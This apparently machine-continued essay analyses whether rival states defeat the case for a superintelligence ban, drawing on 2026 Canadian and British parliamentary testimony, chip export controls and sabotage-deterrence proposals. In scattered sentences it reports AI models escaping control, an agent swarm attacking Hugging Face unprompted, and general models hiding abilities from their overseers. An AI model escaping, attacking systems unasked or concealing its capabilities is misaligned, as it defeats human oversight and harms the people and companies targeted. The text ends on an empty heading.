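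The plan needs a crisis severe enough to change minds in both capitals but mild enough to leave time to sign an agreement. Tessari L'Allié himself had warned that with smarter-than-human AI "we may not get a second chance," so the crisis would have to come from weaker AI. Leaders would also have to interpret it correctly, but they might blame a rival's sabotage or treat it as a fault engineers can fix. The escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 tested this idea on a small scale. Amodei came to favour negotiations with China, while Trump called the warnings a hoax.

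Miotti proposed that Canada act before a crisis by prohibiting superintelligence on its own soil and forming a coalition with other middle powers to prepare the way for an international ban. He cited as precedents the early bans on human cloning by Japan and the United Kingdom, and the disarmament conferences that began at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Canada would lose little by banning a technology that nobody is likely to build there first, but how the coalition would affect Beijing is less clear. Miotti answered that one country moving first has often led others to follow. He told the members that speaking publicly about the danger was the most useful thing they could do.

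In February 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, the Labour peer who had opened the Lords debate on a moratorium, proposed that Britain take the lead. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and the country's part in negotiating earlier treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. He admitted that the international order may be breaking down, but noted that Washington and Moscow had reached a nuclear agreement in the 1980s despite the Cold War.

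Hunt also conceded that the major military powers have "a clear incentive" to use superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, whereas Leahy held that there is no such advantage to gain. Hunt argued that a government that tried could lose control of its own military systems as AI becomes embedded in them, and that no nation has an interest in that outcome. Hunt's version may be easier for a general to believe, but it gives a rival less reason to sign, because a government could accept that risk for a chance at a decisive advantage. He also wrote that agreement was "not only possible but necessary," though the need for a treaty is not evidence that China would accept one.

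### Where the ban would begin

Alfour described a limit to this argument when Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. He said that once superintelligence exists, everyone loses, whichever country built it. Until then, he said, there is "an actual race," because a state that can still control its systems gains a great deal from making them stronger. He added that things would go badly without international agreements (the full exchange is on openparliament.ca).

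This distinction is close to the one Beall had drawn in Washington, and it means that self-interest supports only part of what Alfour wanted. A state that accepts his reasoning will want to avoid the last step to superintelligence but take every earlier step faster than its rival. Alfour acknowledged this, and it was why he left data centres and hacking ability to international agreements.

Leahy told the same hearing that developers probably would not recognise the first superintelligence until too late, since they already discover abilities in their models long after building them. A ban would therefore have to begin before superintelligence, with weaker systems, which are still useful to the states that have them. Alfour called these precursors "a moving target" and said that as methods improve, building superintelligence gets easier and more things count as precursors. If so, the parties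 to a treaty would have to give up more over time, and a rival that accepted the original terms might not accept the later ones.

Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG who testified alongside Bourgon, objected that lawmakers do not know what they would be banning. He said he could not define superintelligence himself, and he questioned putting a moratorium on "a type of technology we're unable to define." He noted that Canadians were still debating what counted as a high-impact AI system, a much more modest term from a recent bill.

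Bourgon replied that AI able to automate thinking in general is different in kind from earlier technologies, and that governments can deal with present and future problems at once. He had already described superintelligence as AI smarter than the smartest humans at every mental task. That definition is clear enough for a debate, but an inspector would need something to measure before the system existed. Even the Future of Life Institute used two definitions. The Statement's introduction refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin wrote "most." A system that outperformed everyone at most mental work but not all of it would be enormously valuable, and whether a state was allowed to build it could depend on which definition applied.

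Miotti drew a more practical distinction, between specialised AI and general-purpose systems. Specialised AI does one kind of job, and its makers can handle the risks. Examples include cancer detectors trained only on medical images and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems learn from nearly everything on the internet, and their makers understand them less as they grow. Adler agreed, saying that a specialised system remains a tool under human control, while a general one can work out that people do not want it to have some ability and hide that ability.

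An inspector could probably tell a protein model from a general one. But today's chatbots are general-purpose systems, and the witnesses did not want to ban today's chatbots. Bourgon said the world could keep them, and Leahy said he and Alfour enjoyed many current AI products and wanted more powerful ones. So the ban would have to separate some general-purpose systems from others, and Miotti's distinction doesn't show where to draw that line. Limits on computing power might give inspectors a boundary they could measure, but they would also restrict the data centres that both Washington and Beijing want for ordinary economic and military reasons.

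### Leaders who disbelieve the danger or trust themselves with it

On 26 January Gurbux Saini, a Liberal member, told Tessari L'Allié that he thought the United States, China and Russia cared only about being the superpower in the field. Tessari L'Allié replied that however much those countries like power, they need to collaborate because AI threatens them too, and he called this "our opening".

His reply works only if their leaders know they are vulnerable. Earlier in the hour, he told Thériault that both governments currently want to use AI to win wars and build the strongest economy, which suggests they see it as a source of power. He also said that neither wants to create systems that would make it lose power. Neither he nor the two later witnesses who sought a ban, Adler and Miotti, cited a statement or decision from Beijing to show that China's leaders think superintelligence would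 do this.

In the second hour, Hardy returned to the question that Alfour had no time to answer. Witnesses kept telling the committee that superintelligence would belong to nobody, he said, so why were all countries racing "as fast as possible towards their own demise?" He then asked the same about companies, and the witnesses answered only that part. Etienne Brisson, who runs a project for people harmed by chatbots, said he believed the companies think they will be able to control it, perhaps as the only small group of people who could. Adler called their plans for control flimsy, including one to have AI systems check that other, more complicated AI systems are behaving. He added that people inside the companies race "regretfully," because they think somebody else will build the technology anyway and that they might do it a little more safely. Miotti said governments must step in because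 companies will not stop themselves, and compared the companies to tobacco firms.

Nobody explained why a government would reason differently from a company. Brisson's and Adler's answers seem to apply easily to governments too. A president may think that his country's scientists can manage what foreigners cannot, or he may fear the technology and build it anyway because he expects his rival to. As Adler pointed out, though, a company controls only its own decisions, while states can bind all their companies and make agreements with one another. That advantage helps if the leaders are frightened and do not trust each other, but not if they aren't frightened.

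The companies are also the best available test of whether believing in the danger is enough to make someone stop. Bourgon quoted Amodei as putting the chance that things go "really, really badly," up to and including extinction, at 25 per cent. Amodei took the risk more seriously than most politicians do, and Anthropic kept building. The button Cohen described to British MPs differs from one that kills everyone one time in four and otherwise brings great wealth or power. Some people would press the second button, especially if they expected someone less careful to press it first. Self-interest will produce a ban only if leaders think disaster is close to certain or are confident that their rivals will hold back too.

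Some of the testimony supports the second possibility. Adler told the committee that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both said within the previous week that they were open to slowing down if others did. Hunt reported that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed. Companies risk little by making these offers while nobody else accepts. Still, the offers suggest that some of those racing want mutual restraint but do not know how to get it, and that verifiable agreements would suit them. The witnesses cited no comparable statement from a government.

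Their main answer to disbelief was education. Bourgon said that the race looks unstoppable while most people do not understand the threat, but that this can change. Miotti reported that about a year after ControlAI began meeting British lawmakers, more than 100 of them had publicly backed action on superintelligence. He said most of the American lawmakers his staff briefed were hearing exactly what was happening in AI for the first time.

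This is decent evidence that explaining the danger can persuade legislators, though ControlAI was reporting on its own campaign, and lawmakers who agree to a briefing may be more open to persuasion than their colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about heads of government. Trump had heard the warnings by September 2026 and rejected them. ControlAI's staff described working in Canada, Britain, the United States and Germany. Nobody told the committee who would make the case in Beijing, or whether Chinese leaders would trust a warning from people whose governments want to stay ahead of them.

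### A rival that stays out

Barrett had also asked whether a country could use AI models to defend itself against those of a hostile state. Alfour did not answer that part directly, but his account of the two regimes implies that such defences might work for a while and would fail against a superintelligence. In January, Thériault had suggested that defending against ever stronger systems was a losing strategy. Tessari L'Allié agreed, and said that neither the United States nor China nor Russia could defend itself against a superhuman AI.

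Leahy had a fuller answer by April 2026, when he appeared before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications as ControlAI's US director. Senator Duncan Wilson told him that stopping superintelligence in some countries would be "like squeezing Jell-O," because the companies would move to places willing to abandon caution. Leahy proposed a global "trust-but-verify regime" that would begin with American allies and, he hoped, extend to potentially hostile nations. He wanted sanctions against those who did not comply, and said that countries should reserve a right to self-defence, as they would against weapons of mass destruction.

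A government that thinks superintelligence is harmless might still obey a ban if it feared what other states would do to it, so the argument no longer depends on the rival's understanding of its own interest. Sanctions or military threats could work against a small country that offered to host the companies. Leahy did not explain to the senators how such measures would work against China, which has nuclear weapons and could respond with sanctions or threats of its own.

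Later in the same session, Leahy used a form of the rival-state objection himself. When Senator Dawn Arnold asked whether people should disengage from AI, he said they should not. He did not support slowing the construction of data centres, because he thought it would mainly move power outside the Western sphere of influence. If Western countries stopped using AI entirely, he said, the companies would go to China or rogue nations and carry on there. This is consistent with his support for a ban, which he wants to apply to everyone and to cover only superintelligence. But it shows that he did not expect China to hold back from AI for its own safety while data centres are still useful.

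Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who testified beside him, agreed that governments would have to coordinate, but she did not see it "happening across the board." She thought the closest they could come was to build partnerships among like-minded jurisdictions, which would probably not include either of the countries Barrett had asked about.

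## The case for limits that do not wait for a rival's consent

A country can also act before China agrees to anything. It can pass safety rules for its own companies, cut off the supply of chips that advanced AI needs, or threaten to sabotage any foreign project that comes close to superintelligence. Most people who propose these measures still want an eventual agreement with Beijing, but they argue that some steps can come first.

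### Safety rules worth having anyway

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told the Canadian ethics committee in February 2026 that Canada and the United States regulate AI less than they regulate sandwiches. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said a health inspector who finds 52 rats in a café's kitchen can stop the owner from selling food, but could not stop him from selling an AI girlfriend for 12-year-olds or releasing a superintelligence. Tegmark wanted Canada to treat AI companies like drug companies. Before releasing a chatbot for children, a company would have to run something like a clinical trial and show that the benefits outweighed the harms.

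A law like this does not depend on what China does. Canada tests medicines to protect the Canadians who take them, and it would have the same reason to test them if no other country did. Tegmark expected American companies to threaten to leave and advised the members to pass the law anyway. He said OpenAI had threatened to leave the European Union over its AI Act and was still there. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told the same hearing that distrust was the main barrier to wider use of AI, so reliable products would also be better for the economy.

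Clark had accepted a version of this argument that put more weight on competition when he agreed with Beall that an accident had set back American nuclear power. On this view, avoiding accidents helps a country stay ahead. The reasoning is plausible, but nuclear power is an imperfect example. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in demand.

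Tegmark's safety rules would probably not slow development much, because they apply when a company releases a product. That weakens the usual objection to safety rules, but it also means that his offer less protection against loss of control than he claimed. He told the members that his law would cover that danger too, since no company could release a system without proving that it would not overthrow the Canadian government. But a company could train a superintelligence in California and use it only in its own offices, and the Canadian rule would never apply.

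David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who testified alongside Tegmark, said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, a regulator who insisted on proof of safety would be banning the most powerful systems, and one who accepted less might let a dangerous system through. Rules that place almost no burden on developers are therefore unlikely to prevent superintelligence. Rules that could prevent it would have to govern work inside the laboratories, and they would slow that work down.

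### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the United States could accept some of that slowing, and he gave two reasons for wanting it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

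Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He considered newer models good subjects for study, and believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Only the last step, coordination with authoritarian states, needed China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted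 bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei called a global pause "unlikely," according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

He wanted democracies to keep their lead over China "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down. To protect that lead, he called for ending sales of AI chips to China and penalizing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model.

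In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He thus accepts the rival-state objection to a pause but not to a slowdown. Whether he can hold both positions depends on the size of the American lead.

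Anthropic's first voluntary limits were small. Amodei said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reported that AI companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. He agreed with Amodei that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thought the lead was larger than Amodei did.

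### How much delay the lead can buy

Suppose American developers would reach some dangerous level of ability a year from now, and Chinese developers seven months later. The Americans could take six months longer than planned and still get there first, but an eight-month delay would put them behind. As long as China's pace stays the same, each month of delay shortens the American lead by a month, whether the Americans stop outright or spread the delay over several years.

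Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months beforehand. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation cuts that lead by about half.

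| American lead | Time until China draws level if American developers stop | Time until China draws level if they work at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 13 months | 13 months | 26 months |

The last row covers the case where China cannot copy American work. If American developers stopped completely, China could probably catch up in seven to nine months by learning from models they had already released. After that it would have no more advanced models to learn from, and on IFP's figures its own compute would not take it past the level at which American developers stopped until about the thirteenth month.

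Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. The lead is long enough for one extra year only under the most generous of these estimates, and none of them allows for two. Getting the rest would require a wider lead or slower progress in China. By comparison, Anthropic's 14-day wait uses little of the lead, even if the company repeats it several times a year.

Kokotajlo's proposal to cut the share of compute that companies use for AI research, from about half to a tenth, would use up far more of the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. A fivefold cut is about 2.3 doublings and would shorten the lead by roughly seven and a half months. That would leave five or six months, and less once China copied anything. ChinaTalk similarly concluded that limits on compute in general would use up a good part of the lead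 but probably not all of it.

This result depends heavily on the starting ratio. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. If the laboratories' ratio were the same, Kokotajlo's cut would remove the whole advantage. IFP's figure is probably the better guide, because it compares the developers who are racing, but the margin is small. These estimates are also based on past rates of progress. Once AI does most of the research, seven months could bring much more progress than before, and a leader who slowed down would give up more.

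A rule that only delayed releases would put less of the American lead at risk. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before selling it, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so ChinaTalk expects little change in the balance between the two countries. However, nobody has measured how much each Chinese release depends on American models. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, suggested that coordination among American laboratories might be enough to slow frontier development and keep the lead, but called this speculation. Delaying releases would not limit self-improvement, since a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

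Copying may be getting harder anyway. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and that Anthropic says early evidence suggests this and other defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. If that lasts, the lead should grow towards IFP's 13 months and could allow more delay. But Anthropic expects people to find ways round the defences, and resellers in China still offer access to its models through foreign intermediaries.

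People sometimes measure how far China trails the United States in AI by comparing open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which run only on computers their owners control. This is a mistake, because American companies also release open models and a Chinese company can keep its best system to itself. The mistake is easy to make because many of the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Clark's estimate that DeepSeek was six months behind, for example, compared open Chinese models with leading American models, most of them closed.

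The gap between open and closed models is a guide to how soon anyone, including a small criminal group, could have a given ability. The race between states depends on the best system that a Chinese laboratory or ministry can run, whether or not it is public. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models tomorrow, open models would fall further behind closed ones, but China's own systems would be no less capable.

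### Cutting off the chips

Krueger gave the Canadian committee a more drastic answer. He said the main argument in the United States against stopping the race was that China would build superintelligence if America did not. "This is false," he said. He argued that governments could stop everyone by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, because the supply chain consists of so few companies. He allowed that less costly ways might exist, but thought this one worth the cost if necessary.

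The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, knows how to build. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly) and a difficult packaging process to join the two. American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes packaging and memory as recent bottlenecks. It says that the United States and its allies control leading chip design and manufacturing equipment, and that their chips are at least a generation ahead of anything China can produce on its own. A handful of governments could therefore stop production of the best chips without China's consent.

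No government has tried that. The United States has instead tried to keep the best chips from China while buying as many as it can for itself. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* describes a policy of denying China both advanced chips and the means to make its own. The policy began under the first Trump administration and grew under Joe Biden. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that Washington drew in Japan and the Netherlands despite their reluctance, and that both still resist parts of the policy.

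The United States loosened its limits on chip exports to China as 2026 began. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified to senators for Anthropic and called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He praised the administration for keeping Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, out of China. He urged it to resist pressure to export the slightly older H200, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. By mid-January the administration had decided to sell H200s to China anyway. In testimony published by FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, a witness told a House committee that the decision damaged Trump's own goal of winning.

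Supporters of tighter controls spent the rest of the year trying to reverse this. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House committee on China in April that the competition "all comes down to compute," since both countries have talent and money. Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued for export controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June (Feith 2026). In September Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment at all, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. By November he was backing three bills on the subject. The administration had meanwhile agreed to sell China some of the hardware needed to compete in AI, although it believed every month of the race counted.

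Smugglers and Chinese factories are the main obstacles to denial. The smuggling that Beall described shows that some chips get past the controls, but the controls may still work well enough to slow China. IFP's sixteenfold gap remains even after counting the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. FDD lists as a myth the claim that China's chip industry is only "nanoseconds" behind America's. Controls give China a strong reason to build up that industry, but doing so takes years. Krueger thought superintelligence was about five years away, so a delay of a few years could matter a great deal, though it would matter less to a ban meant to last for decades.

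Krueger's own proposal avoids the smuggling problem because the chips would no longer be made. It would be extremely expensive for the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips and would give up new ones. China would keep its existing chips, and its factories, which had been a generation behind, would become the most advanced still running. Krueger wanted international action, and his plan does seem to need either Chinese cooperation or some way of shutting those factories down. He showed that China's progress is not inevitable, but he did not show that other countries can stop it alone.

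Denial could also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). One Chinese analyst complained that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Another noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and the company does stand to gain from controls that hold them back. The New Indian Express made a related criticism, citing a formal model of a two-country race in which the country that is behind stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

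Amodei could reply that the controls gain time even if they change nobody's mind in Beijing. That is fair for a year or two. But Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether America wants a lead for safety or for domination, and Amodei has said he wants it for more than safety.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If China kept going with its own chips, other states could still threaten its AI projects directly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a strategy around this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They named it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this strategy, any state that sought AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals might first spy on the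 project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a model's training, and as a last resort physically attack the data centres.

For an American threat of sabotage to work, China would only have to think that the United States would carry it out. It would not have to agree to anything or believe that superintelligence is uncontrollable. China could also sabotage an American project, which gives Washington a reason for restraint even if it trusts its own engineers completely.

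Sabotage could start a war. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is an attack on that country, and its government might retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it has happened and everyone can see it. A state sabotaging an AI project would have to act before its rival finished, on intelligence that could be wrong. As The New Indian Express pointed out, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A government that expected sabotage might also hide its project or hurry to finish it.

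Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answered that they were largely describing a situation that already exists. Great powers can sabotage one another's AI projects, and they will have a motive to do so if a rival seems about to gain permanent dominance. It would then be safer for them to say in advance what they would treat as a threat and how they would respond, starting with the mildest measures. This is a reasonable argument for being clear about red lines, but it does not remove the risk of misjudging when a state has crossed one. No state has yet tested such a threat against an AI project.

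ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence at home and deter its development elsewhere. Leahy took the same approach when he mentioned sanctions and self-defence to the Canadian senators. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, wanted the United States to keep competing in AI. A state that has banned superintelligence at home can more credibly claim that it is threatening a rival for the sake of safety rather than to win. But Canada could not deter China alone, so the threat would have to come from the United States, which has no such ban.

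In his written statement to Congress, Beall (2025) compared the two countries' position to that of the superpowers in the Cuban missile crisis. Threats and a bargain both helped end that crisis. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and quietly removed its own missiles from Turkey.

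## How legislators have answered the objection

A Canadian MP or a British peer can question witnesses, speak in debates and introduce bills, but cannot cut off a rival's chips or threaten its data centres. Some legislators have used these powers to answer the objection, and others to endorse it or to raise matters they thought more pressing. The legislators quoted here are selected examples, so they show which positions have been taken in public but not how common each one is.

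### Peers who doubt a moratorium

On 29 January 2026, in Lord Hunt's debate on an international moratorium, the Conservative Lord Markham accepted most of the objection. He called the roughly 10 per cent risk that some experts talk about "pretty significant," but said that regulation works only if everyone in the world follows it. He noted that North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though building them takes enriched uranium and infrastructure that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. According to Hansard, he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda getting there first than about development in the West, and he opposed "a one-sided moratorium which ties our hands behind our backs."

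Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, so that last remark addressed something he had not proposed. Markham's point about hiding is more serious, because if he is right a treaty would fail too. But it does not fit how companies build the most powerful systems today. Three days earlier, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI had told the Canadian ethics committee that the data centres involved can cover as much ground as a small town and are visible from satellites. Al-Qaeda has no such data centres. Markham could still be right if cheaper methods make large data centres unnecessary.

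Markham proposed spending heavily on checking models and looking for a "kill switch," then offering any switch that worked to every developer in the world. This kind of cooperation would need no treaty, since a government that feared losing control of its AI would want the switch for itself. Nobody has yet shown that such a switch would work on a superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the British government later rejected a proposal for emergency powers to switch off an AI model, and argued that the measure could work only with international agreement.

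Other peers had narrower doubts. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but said it was impossible in the short term because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was in the White House and would probably obstruct others who tried. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineer and crossbencher, talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, said that moratoriums would not work and that Britain should cooperate with countries that already regulate AI, such as South Korea and Australia.

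None of them concluded that Britain should do nothing. Neville-Jones wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and companies to report on their use of AI and submit to audits. Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models, which at the time it did only by voluntary agreement. Someone who believes that the great powers will never accept limits therefore has a reason to oppose a moratorium, but not a reason to oppose regulating companies at home.

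### Turning to present harms

In Ottawa in December 2025, Michael Barrett asked what a treaty would achieve if Russia or China stayed outside it. On 26 January 2026, he instead asked Wyatt Tessari L'Allié what evidence justified urgent federal action and how Canada could avoid policies "driven by fear." Tessari L'Allié replied that current harms did not by themselves justify a response from the whole of government, but that they were early warnings and what mattered was where they were heading.

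Barrett spoke of chatbots that had counselled vulnerable people to kill themselves and of sexual deepfakes made from pictures of children, and concluded that "we might first have to address these very real and serious challenges" (Canadian House of Commons, 2026). In the second hour he accepted that superintelligence would be an existential crisis for the species, then asked again about chatbots and deepfakes. Michael Cooper, a fellow Conservative, also spent most of his time on protecting children. Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked mainly about labelling AI-generated content and what companies should disclose.

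A law against deepfakes avoids the objection, because Canadians would benefit from it whatever China did. Such a law can work even when the culprit is abroad. Tessari L'Allié explained that Canada cannot easily stop a teenager in a Russian basement from making a deepfake, but it can tell Google to take the image down quickly if Google wants to do business in Canada. Canada would not have the same leverage over a laboratory that never offered its system to Canadians.

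The witnesses in the second hour argued against dealing with one problem before the other. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, said competition caused both, since companies that race neglect their safeguards. Miotti pointed out that Grok, the xAI model behind a recent scandal over sexual images, was a general-purpose system that could also write code and make plans. He thought existing law should deal with the present harms while governments worked on superintelligence separately. But parliamentary time is limited, and Barrett's order of priorities would postpone the question he had raised in December.

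Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, also focused on domestic law. In September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new statutory oversight system, warning that existing legislation could not manage the risks, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Parliament could adopt those recommendations without waiting for other countries. A committee's report is usually a better guide to parliamentary opinion than one member's questions, because members of several parties have to agree on its text. The Canadian transcripts are evidence only of what individual members thought, and the ethics committee was still hearing witnesses in February 2026.

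### Technology beyond the reach of national law

Abdelhaq Sari, the Liberal who had doubted in December that countries would reach an agreement, gave his reasons in January. He said digital technology is usually "extraterritorial," because a person in Canada can run software made elsewhere. Miotti had compared AI to nuclear weapons and human cloning, and Sari objected that both are tied much more closely to a place. He did not think a government could halt or slow the creation of AI, but he thought it could teach people to use AI well and make the country less vulnerable to it.

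Sari also asked whether Canada could achieve digital sovereignty, meaning control over the computers and software it depends on. Tessari L'Allié agreed that it mattered. He said that Canada buys most of its computing power from American data centres and that a sudden cut-off would greatly hinder its economy.

Sari is right about finished models, which anyone can copy and run. His argument is weaker for the training of new ones, which takes place in very large data centres subject to the laws of the country they are in. Most of these are in the United States, which is a difficulty for Canada but also a reason for Canadian diplomacy. Sari, by contrast, took the spread of digital technology as a sign that diplomacy could do little.

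In a related question, Gurbux Saini asked the witnesses how the Canadian government could control the companies when most of them are not Canadian. Etienne Brisson, who runs the project for people harmed by chatbots, suggested that Canadians could sue in American courts, and said tobacco companies had changed only when it began to cost them money. Lawsuits can punish harm that has already happened, but they offer little protection against a disaster that leaves no one able to sue.

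On the same day in London, a peer started from Sari's premise and reached the opposite conclusion. The peer said that regulation of superintelligence would have to be global because research can take place practically anywhere, and that Britain should be using its "considerable convening power" to bring that about. Westminster Brief published the exchange.

### Asking what the great powers want

Luc Thériault treated the rival's intentions as an open question. He asked Tessari L'Allié whether he was optimistic, given superpowers' interest in increasing their power, and then asked about the United States and China, "What's their goal?" In the same exchange, Tessari L'Allié said that neither country wanted AI that would cost it power.

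Thériault next asked why governments did not simply negotiate a global ban if the head of Anthropic admitted to understanding perhaps 3 per cent of what goes on inside these systems. Tessari L'Allié said that if companies in downtown Montreal were developing a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, nobody would talk about balancing safety against other goals, and the government would send in the police. He agreed that a global agreement could become a ban, or "could at least provide a break."

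No police force can enter a laboratory in another country without that country's permission, so the comparison doesn't help with a government that refuses. But Thériault asked the right question, because a treaty can only succeed if it offers both great powers something they want, and a member who assumes that China will refuse has no reason to look at what China wants. Unfortunately, the people he asked were not specialists on China. Tessari L'Allié called himself "more of a generalist," and his comments on Beijing's motives were reasonable speculation.

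### The peers who wanted diplomacy

Several speakers in the Lords debate thought that the existence of rivals was the reason to negotiate. Hunt repeated an example that Baroness Harding had given at question time that Monday. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, when they could keep embryos alive for only two days. Harding said that settling the moral question early had calmed public fears and later given Britain a competitive advantage in the field.

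This is a good answer to the claim that a country which regulates first must lose its industry, but a weaker one to the rival-state objection. A country that kept embryos alive for longer would have gained no power over Britain, so the Ministry of Defence had no reason to worry about falling behind.

Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, made the proposal that best answers the objection. She wanted Britain to lead the way to a moratorium "with verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations." Because the moratorium would depend on those commitments, it would not have bound one country alone, which was Markham's fear. She suggested starting in the Commonwealth, whose parliamentary association had already produced a declaration on responsible AI in Kuala Lumpur. The Commonwealth could help draft an agreement, but it includes neither the United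 States nor China, the two countries whose signatures matter most, and could not commit them to it.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope" and admitted it would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce. His party colleague Lord Clement-Jones was more optimistic because of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. He told the House that every country had signed it within two years, during the Cold War. In fact it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. He also noted that the United States had rejected moratoria and that Britain had not joined the 60 countries that signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain would therefore be asking others for a binding commitment soon after declining a much looser one.

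Hunt had asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, did not mention any. She called international collaboration "essential" and described what Britain was already doing. The AI Security Institute had begun coordinating a network of 10 countries that work on measuring advanced AI, and Britain had helped shape the Council of Europe's convention on AI and a scientific panel at the United Nations. These efforts help governments understand AI and agree on principles, but they do not stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

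Lloyd's closing remarks contained a mild version of the argument, though she never said that Britain should hold back because China would not. She said that Britain's resilience and strategic advantage depended on being competitive, and that "it matters who influences and builds the models." The government was putting more than £500 million into helping British AI start-ups. Five days later another minister, Lord Leong, told Baroness Berger that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). So the government's caution did not come from a belief that the technology was too distant to matter.

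### Burnham's Manchester compact

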